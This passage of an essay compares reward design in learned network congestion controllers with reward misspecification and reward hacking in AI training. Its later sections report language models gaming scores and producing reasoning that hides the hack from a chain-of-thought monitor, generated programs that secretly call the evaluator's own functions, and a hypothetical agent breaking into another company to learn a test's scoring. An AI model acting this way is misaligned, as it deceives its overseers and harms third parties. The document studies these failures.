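Designers can also put restrictions on the controller itself. In *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022) tried to stop Aurora from hogging bandwidth. They wrote a short program that tracks Aurora's actions during training. After two rate increases in a row, it forbids a third until Aurora has held or lowered its rate. If Aurora breaks the rule, a penalty of 4.5 replaces its normal reward for that step.

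Ordinary Aurora broke the rule in about 9 to 11% of steps, and the new version in about 0.34%. Both reached similar rewards, but the new version needed about 40,000 rounds of training instead of 3,000. Penalties below 2 did not make Aurora follow the rule, and penalties of 10 or more disrupted its learning of the main task.

This shows that a designer can train a simple habit into Aurora. Yerushalmi and colleagues counted rate increases but didn't measure any other sender's throughput, so their result doesn't show that the habit helps other users. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the rule measures the wrong concept. An agent can obey it by raising its rate twice, holding it once and repeating, and so take the whole link a little more slowly. An agent that already has 95% of the link can obey it by holding its rate forever, while a flow with only 5% has to take longer to catch up.

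The penalty is also part of the reward, so Aurora can still break the rule when doing so increases its total reward. Yerushalmi and colleagues mention earlier work in which hand-written rules override a trained agent's decisions instead. Such an override would enforce this rule every time, but a rule about consecutive increases would still not address anyone's share.

### Controllers with partial proofs

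*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) uses mathematical proofs during training. The system, later renamed Canopy, starts from Orca and trains it to satisfy properties that a program can check. One property is that the controller must not increase its congestion window if recent queueing delays have all been high, and must not reduce it if they have all been low. Another is that a 5% error in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

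To check a property, the program takes a range of delays and calculates a range of windows certain to include every window the neural network could choose for them. If the property allows all of those windows, it holds for every delay in the range. If it allows only some of them, the controller gets partial credit. This credit makes up a quarter of the training reward, and Orca's usual reward makes up the rest.

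The calculated range can be wider than the real one, so a failed proof doesn't necessarily mean the controller would misbehave. To make the check more precise, Yang and colleagues split the input range into 50 pieces during testing. All 50 passed the high-delay rule in 50 to 66% of time steps, two to four times as often as with Orca. All 50 passed the measurement-error rule in 44 to 70% of time steps, while Orca almost never passed. The proofs cover many individual decisions but don't guarantee how the controller will behave throughout a connection.

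Yang and colleagues tested the controller with one sender and one receiver on 22 traces of changing link capacity, 18 of them artificial. With a buffer of five times the bandwidth-delay product, the controller's 95th-percentile queueing delay was 29 to 78% lower than Orca's.

Shorter queues would help other people on the link, but there were no competing flows to benefit. The high-delay rule might also harm the controller's own user. If a Cubic flow kept the queue long, the rule would prevent the controller from speeding up, and the controller could lose most of its bandwidth, as Vivace does.

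Both properties concern only what the controller measures and how it responds. Harm to a Cubic flow also depends on how Cubic reacts, so proving a limit on harm would require modeling Cubic and the link too. A designer could use this method without anyone else's cooperation, but would need a reason to choose properties that protect other people.

### Searching for bad conditions

*CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) trains a second agent to make a congestion controller perform badly. In one set of tests, this adversary alters the controller's measurement of the lowest RTT by up to 50% in either direction. In another, it varies the link's capacity between 1 and 96 Mbps, with a limit on how abruptly it can do so. The adversary is trained to reduce the share of the capacity that the controller uses, and a penalty discourages it from doing this simply by shortening the queue.

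| Controller | Drop in link use with false RTTs | Drop in link use with hostile capacity changes |
|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 3 points | 7 points |
| Orca | 8 points | 12 points |
| Vegas | 10 points | 17 points |
| BBR | 15 points | not tested |
| Illinois | not tested | 18 points |
| Cubic | not tested | 19 points |
| TCP LP | not tested | 30 points |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the learned controllers are more robust than the hand-written ones. They attribute this to faster reactions, since Orca and Canopy changed their windows much more than the others and followed the available capacity more closely. Further training on hostile conditions raised Orca's use of the link from 85% to 92% in one difficult test.

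These results don't show that the controllers are safe for other users. Competing traffic appears only as changes in the link's capacity, which don't depend on how much the controller's packets delay anyone else. Pensieve's simulator had a similar limitation. On a real shared link, the fast reactions that score well here could let a controller take capacity that a Cubic flow has just given up.

TCP LP's result shows the problem most clearly. It is designed for background transfers, so it uses only spare capacity and backs off as soon as delay suggests that other traffic needs the link. It lost the most in this test partly because it worked as intended. Chen and colleagues say they aren't criticising its design, but a company that chose algorithms by this score would reject the one that yields most readily to other traffic.

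In their runs without an adversary, Canopy's 95th-percentile queueing delay was about 46 milliseconds, compared with 13 for Orca, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported lower delays for Canopy than for Orca. The two groups used different buffer sizes and may have used different trained versions. A property that shortens queues in one set of tests may therefore not do so in another.

Adversarial testing could still help enforce a limit on harm, because it searches for bad conditions that a fixed set of tests might miss. Chen and colleagues point out that the adversary could target fairness if its reward were changed, but they leave this to future work. Testers would first have to put a Cubic flow on the link, and the adversary could then look for the links and traffic patterns where a controller harms that flow most.

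## How does this compare with misspecified rewards in AI training?

A tester who suspects that a controller harms Cubic can put a Cubic flow on the link and measure how much the flow slows down. People who train AI models also write down a score and let a program search for behaviour that raises it, but they often don't know in advance which harm to measure.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes one part of this problem, which it calls negative side effects. In its example, a robot that has to move a box across a room knocks over a vase on the way, because its objective covers only moving the box. The paper adds that the aim is to avoid negative externalities, since there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

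### Goals that compete for one resource

The robot could have gone around the vase, but on a full link, one sender can't gain throughput unless another loses it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this harder case, in which the things an objective leaves out depend on the same resource as the things it includes.

In their model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. A constraint limits the attributes jointly, so raising one eventually means lowering another. The person gives a robot a proxy for this utility that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes it.

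If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one weren't, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher, so it wouldn't have settled.

This doesn't yet show that the person ends up worse off. To show that, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that, for any utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to something impossible or something the person dislikes. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the person's utility eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy mentions and whatever route the robot takes. If the condition fails, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can maximise without this loss. Diminishing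 returns, together with some technical requirements, are enough to satisfy the condition.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 for each, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no value can fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others, for a total of about 14.1.

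The two uploads on a 10 Mbps link fit this model. The attributes are their throughputs, which can total at most 10 Mbps. An objective that includes only one of them drives the other to zero, much as Aurora did in the tests by Liao and colleagues. The harm depends on the utility. If only the total matters, a split of 10 and 0 is as good as 5 and 5, and the compactness condition fails because throughput can move from one user to the other without changing the utility. If the utility is the sum of the logarithms of the throughputs, the loss grows without limit as the slower upload approaches zero.

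Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how a person can benefit from an incomplete proxy by replacing it regularly. At each step, the proxy should include the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource. This guarantees an improvement as long as the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The robot must also be efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps an included one. Without that assumption, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off at once.

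Neither assumption holds on the public Internet. Senders change their rates many times a second, and nobody watches all of them and rewrites their objectives. A sender that fills a deep buffer also isn't efficient in this sense, because once the link is full, a longer queue delays everyone without adding throughput.

### When can a proxy be hacked?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop the resource constraint and ask when raising any proxy could lower the true objective. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

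J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected total score. In other words, the proxy and the true objective rank the two policies in opposite orders. A tie on either side doesn't count.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally important to its owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. In this example, leaving things out is safe only if together they matter no more than the least important thing the proxy includes. An objective that counts one sender and leaves out 99 others fails this test if the true objective values them all equally.

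Small errors in the weights also matter. Suppose the true objective is throughput minus delay, in suitable units, and the proxy gives delay a weight of 0.9 instead of 1:

| Policy | Throughput | Delay | True objective | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gentle | 4 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| Fast | 10 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.50 |
| Fast with probability 58%, otherwise idle | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.90 | 3.19 |

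The proxy ranks idle, gentle and fast in the right order, so it is unhackable if these are the only policies. But a sender could also toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between fast and idle. The proxy ranks this gamble above the gentle policy, while the true objective ranks it below.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If a controller can choose among all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Restricting the choice to policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy doesn't remove the problem. But with a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true objective in a useful way. The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and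 action.

The gamble in the table lowers the true objective by just 0.1, and a program that maximised the proxy would choose the fast policy anyway, which is also best on the true objective. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. It also counts policies that no training run would find, and a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adopts. The definition uses a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true objective are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true objective than the reference policy. By this definition, the proxy in the table is not hackable when the gentle policy is the reference. The average-speed proxy that led cars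 to block the on-ramp is hackable, because commutes were far longer than with human drivers.

### Would an impact penalty protect a rival flow?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a suitable proxy would be safe if the robot could keep every omitted attribute exactly as it was, because any gain in the proxy's score would then be a gain for the person. But the omitted attributes are usually the ones nobody thought to list, so some researchers have tried to penalise an agent's impact in general.

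One such penalty is attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). For taking action a in state s, the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the original reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ is the most the agent could achieve on goal i if it took the action now and pursued that goal from then on. The agent is therefore penalized for any action that raises or lowers what it could achieve on these goals later. Breaking a vase brings a large penalty if some auxiliary goal depends on the vase, because no later action can restore it.

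A starved flow is different because it recovers once the other sender slows down. To see how much this matters, suppose two flows each have 5 Mbps on a 10 Mbps link, and one of them uses this penalty. That flow's original reward is its share of the link, and it discounts future rewards by 1% per step, as Aurora does. To give the penalty the best chance of working, assume that the only auxiliary goal is the other flow's throughput and that the other flow immediately uses any capacity that becomes free.

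If doing nothing means keeping the current rate, the most the sender could achieve for its rival is 5 Mbps now and 10 Mbps in every later step, a discounted total of 995. If it takes the whole link now, the rival gets nothing in this step but could still have 10 Mbps in every later one, for a total of 990. The penalty is 5/995 of λ, or about 0.005λ, and it applies only once, because keeping the whole link counts as doing nothing from then on. The sender gains half the link in every step, which is worth 50 in total, so the penalty would deter it only if λ were about 10,000 or more.

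Any λ large enough to stop a sender from taking its neighbour's half of a link would also stop a newcomer from claiming a half of its own. When a rival has all 10 Mbps, a newcomer that claims half takes away 5 Mbps and gains half the link, so it faces almost exactly the same penalty and the same reward. Because the formula counts changes in either direction, it would also penalise a sender that has the whole link for giving some back.

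The designer could instead define doing nothing as sending nothing. The penalty is then 0.01λ per step when the sender uses the whole link and 0.005λ when it uses half. Because the reward and the penalty are both proportional to the sending rate, the sender uses the whole link if λ is below 100 and stops sending if λ is above 100, and no value of λ makes it prefer an equal share.

A real sender would do even worse, because it can't observe its rival's throughput. If its auxiliary goals were about its own throughput and delay, the penalty would protect the sender's own options.

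Keeping the rival's throughput exactly constant would at least prevent starvation. The sender could then use only spare capacity, as TCP LP tries to do, but a newcomer would still get nothing on a full link. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell avoid this in their last result by having the person choose two attributes at each step, the one that brings the most utility per unit of resource and the one that brings the least. The robot may trade only between those two, with everything else fixed. They prove that this method leads to the best possible state.

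When a link's utility is the sum of the logarithms of its flows' rates, an extra megabit adds the most utility when it goes to the slowest flow and the least when it goes to the fastest. Maximizing utility therefore means moving capacity from the fastest flow to the slowest until all rates are equal. This requires knowing every flow's rate, which a router can measure much more easily than a sender can.

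### When the objective is exactly what its owner wants

In all three works, the true objective belongs to one person or group, and the proxy fails because it doesn't match what they want. A network objective can cause the same harm even when it matches exactly what its owner wants.

Suppose a controller's owner cares only about fast uploads. An objective that counts only the owner's throughput and delay can be complete, and it would be unhackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because it can rank every policy as the owner does. The neighbour's throughput still falls to its minimum, for the same reason as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but this doesn't lower the owner's utility.

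Network designers can use only some of the work on AI training, because asking the owner for feedback brings an objective closer to the owner's wishes, which may include taking the whole link. Protecting a neighbour who shares the link requires changing what the owner gains by taking all of it, for example through fair queueing or a congestion charge.

An AI developer usually has more reason to fix a bad objective. If a language model earns high rewards by giving poor answers, the developer ends up with a worse product. But this incentive is weaker when most of the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

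Objectives in network research are short formulas, so anyone who reads Aurora's reward can see that it leaves out other flows. Developers of language models often can't write their reward as a formula that people can check this way. Many train a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Others use automatic checkers, such as tests for code. Errors are then hidden in the reward model's weights or in cases the tests don't cover, and people usually find them only after a model has exploited them. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

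A toy experiment suggests how much easier the problem is when someone can list the errors. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a robot that could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The proxy was a sensor's count of cells that didn't look dirty. An agent trained on this proxy delivered none of the four pieces of dirt to the bin. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for still carrying some at the end, and the new agent delivered two pieces.

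In this small world, every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's hands, so the penalty exactly equals the gap between the proxy and the true objective. Nobody could write such a complete list of outcomes for a reward model that scores essays. The penalty alone may not explain the new agent's improvement, because half of each training batch came from demonstrations of genuine cleaning. The agent also finished its final run still carrying a piece of dirt.

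### Reasoning that doesn't mention the reward

Modern language models often write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have a second model check this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) tested whether such a monitor can detect a misspecified reward.

They took three openly available models and trained two versions of each on three tasks. One version received the true reward and the other a misspecified one, while the prompts were identical. The share of hacked answers in each version was as follows:

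| Task | True reward | Misspecified reward | Hacked answers, true reward | Hacked answers, misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | For staying within the limit | For exceeding it | 0% | 100% |
| Score two answers that people liked equally, one from Gemini and one from Claude | For equal scores | For scoring Gemini 0.9 and Claude 0.1 | 0% | 93 to 100% |
| Solve a coding problem | For passing all ten tests | For passing some tests but not all | 11 to 15% | 59 to 67% |

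The monitor read the task and the reasoning and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18% of the hacked answers on average. In the word-limit task, some answers were three times the limit even though the reasoning was mostly about staying within it.

Yan and Hewitt also measured whether the monitor could identify which reward a model had been trained on. They multiplied the share of misspecified models' outputs that it flagged by the share of the other models' outputs that it cleared. The product averaged 0.17, below the 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) expected from flagging outputs by coin toss, because the monitor missed so many of the misspecified models' outputs.

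They attribute this to the models reasoning mainly about what the prompt asks. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training could change the answers without the change appearing in the reasoning. Earlier work had shown that models learn to hide their intentions when developers penalise suspicious reasoning. In this case, the reasoning was misleading even though nobody penalised it.

The experiment's misspecified rewards were more extreme than most real ones. A real set of tests with gaps would still reward a correct program, but here a program that passed every test earned no reward. The hack rates therefore aren't evidence of how often models cheat in practice. The experiment is more informative about how visible a hack is once a model has learned it.

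A word count would have caught every hack in the first task. Yan and Hewitt chose tasks with checkable answers so they could identify the hacks with certainty, but developers most need a monitor when they have no such check. Network researchers can do without a monitor because they can measure the harm to a competing flow directly.

Yan and Hewitt propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing the true reward. They collect answers from throughout training that earned different rewards, and ask a language model to guess what the reward favours. They add each guess to an untrained model's prompt, keep the one that raises its reward the most, and then train with that guess in the prompt. The trained model's reasoning became much more open, with statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitoring scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure.

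This makes a bad reward visible but doesn't correct it. It resembles Thaker and colleagues' proposal that designers declare their utilities, except that here a program infers the utilities from behaviour. It could be useful for network controllers too, but if a controller favours its own user, its designer would usually know that already.

The task with Gemini and Claude is the closest of the three to a network side effect. If a company used the biased judge to choose between products, some of the harm would fall on Claude's developer, which had no part in the training.

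### Language models that write network algorithms

Language models can also write congestion control algorithms themselves. He, Gottipati and colleagues (2025), in *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models*, gave four of them the source code of BBR and asked for improvements. Each model produced 3,000 versions. About 3,600 of the 12,000 compiled, and the researchers tested those on emulated links based on recordings from broadband, satellite, 4G and 5G networks. The score was

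u = (T − T₀)/T₀ − 10 · (D − D₀)/D₀

where T and D are the new version's throughput and latency, and T₀ and D₀ are those of the original BBR.

The best version had 27% more throughput than the original and almost the same latency. Adjusting BBR's existing settings by hand-picked amounts had gained only about 10%.

The score doesn't measure effects on other flows, and the tests had no competing flows. He et al. measured how much a client could download in ten seconds and, in a separate test, the latency of small requests with 4-kilobyte responses. A version that kept the buffer full during a large download would delay everyone else on a shared link. But such small responses hardly build a queue, so its latency score would probably not suffer.

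It's unclear whether the new versions would take more bandwidth from Cubic than the original does. After a packet loss, the best version from OpenAI's o1-preview lowers BBR's sending rate and cuts the cap on unacknowledged data from about two BDP to one or less. The higher cap lets the first version of BBR hold a large share against Cubic, so the o1-preview version might take less. The best version overall, from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, also reduces its window after losses.

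The best version from GPT-4o could have the opposite effect. It compares its recent throughput with BBR's estimate of the available bandwidth and becomes more aggressive if the throughput is lower. This may help it use idle capacity on an otherwise empty link. But its throughput would also fall below the estimate when another user starts a download, and it would then compete more aggressively with that user.

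The score did not favour the gentler versions. All three raised throughput by more than 25% with almost no change in latency, so their scores were nearly equal, even though they might affect other users' traffic very differently. If the tests included competing flows but the score still left out their performance, a small gain from taking other users' capacity could decide which of the many candidates won.

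In *Glia* (Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents designed a method for assigning requests to processors in a cluster that runs language models. The score was the average time to complete a request across the whole cluster, so a method couldn't improve it by speeding up one user's requests if that delayed other users' requests by more in total.

The agents found that 26% of requests had to restart because processors ran out of memory, and that these requests took about 11 seconds longer on average than the rest. The resulting method completed requests 2.2 times faster on average than the standard method, which chooses the processor with the shortest queue.

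An average can still hide harm to a minority. Suppose a 1-second and a 10-second request arrive together at a processor that handles one request at a time. Running the short one first gives completion times of 1 and 11 seconds, an average of 6, while the other order gives 10 and 11, an average of 10.5. Minimising the average therefore favours short requests, and if they kept arriving, a long one could wait indefinitely. But one operator runs the whole cluster and would hear from the customer whose request never finished.

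Programs can also exploit the test that scores them instead of the users. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to write programs that reduce the cost of moving data between cloud providers. Each program's score was 1/(1 + cost in dollars). Some programs searched the running software for functions with names like "eval" and "sim", used them to test several answers in secret, and submitted the best one.

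Genuine programs reached a score of about 0.01, or a cost of $99. The exploits typically scored above 0.015, which means a cost below about $66. Sakarvadia and colleagues noticed the exploits by reading the programs, then discarded every result above 0.015. This removed the highest-scoring exploits, but one that scored 0.012 would have stayed in the results. They don't report how many programs were exploits.

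Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, found that more capable models exploited their evaluator more often. Their task was to pack circles into a square, so the result may not carry over to networks, but it fits Pan and colleagues' finding that larger controllers did worse with several flawed proxies. In this kind of algorithm search, each round builds on the highest-scoring programs so far, so one successful cheat can spread through all later rounds. Ishibashi and colleagues had a second agent inspect each program and reject those that exploited the evaluator without solving the problem.

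Such an inspector would have rejected the cloud programs but would have no reason to reject a version of BBR that starves Cubic. That version would achieve the throughput it reports, using ordinary congestion control code. To catch it, somebody would have to tell the inspector that harm to other flows matters, or include those flows in the test.

An AI system trying to do well in an evaluation could also harm people outside the evaluation. Suppose an agent in a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems to find out how the test was scored. The objective would be misspecified, because the agent's developer wouldn't have wanted the break-in. Pursuing the objective would also cause an externality, because the other company would suffer the damage.
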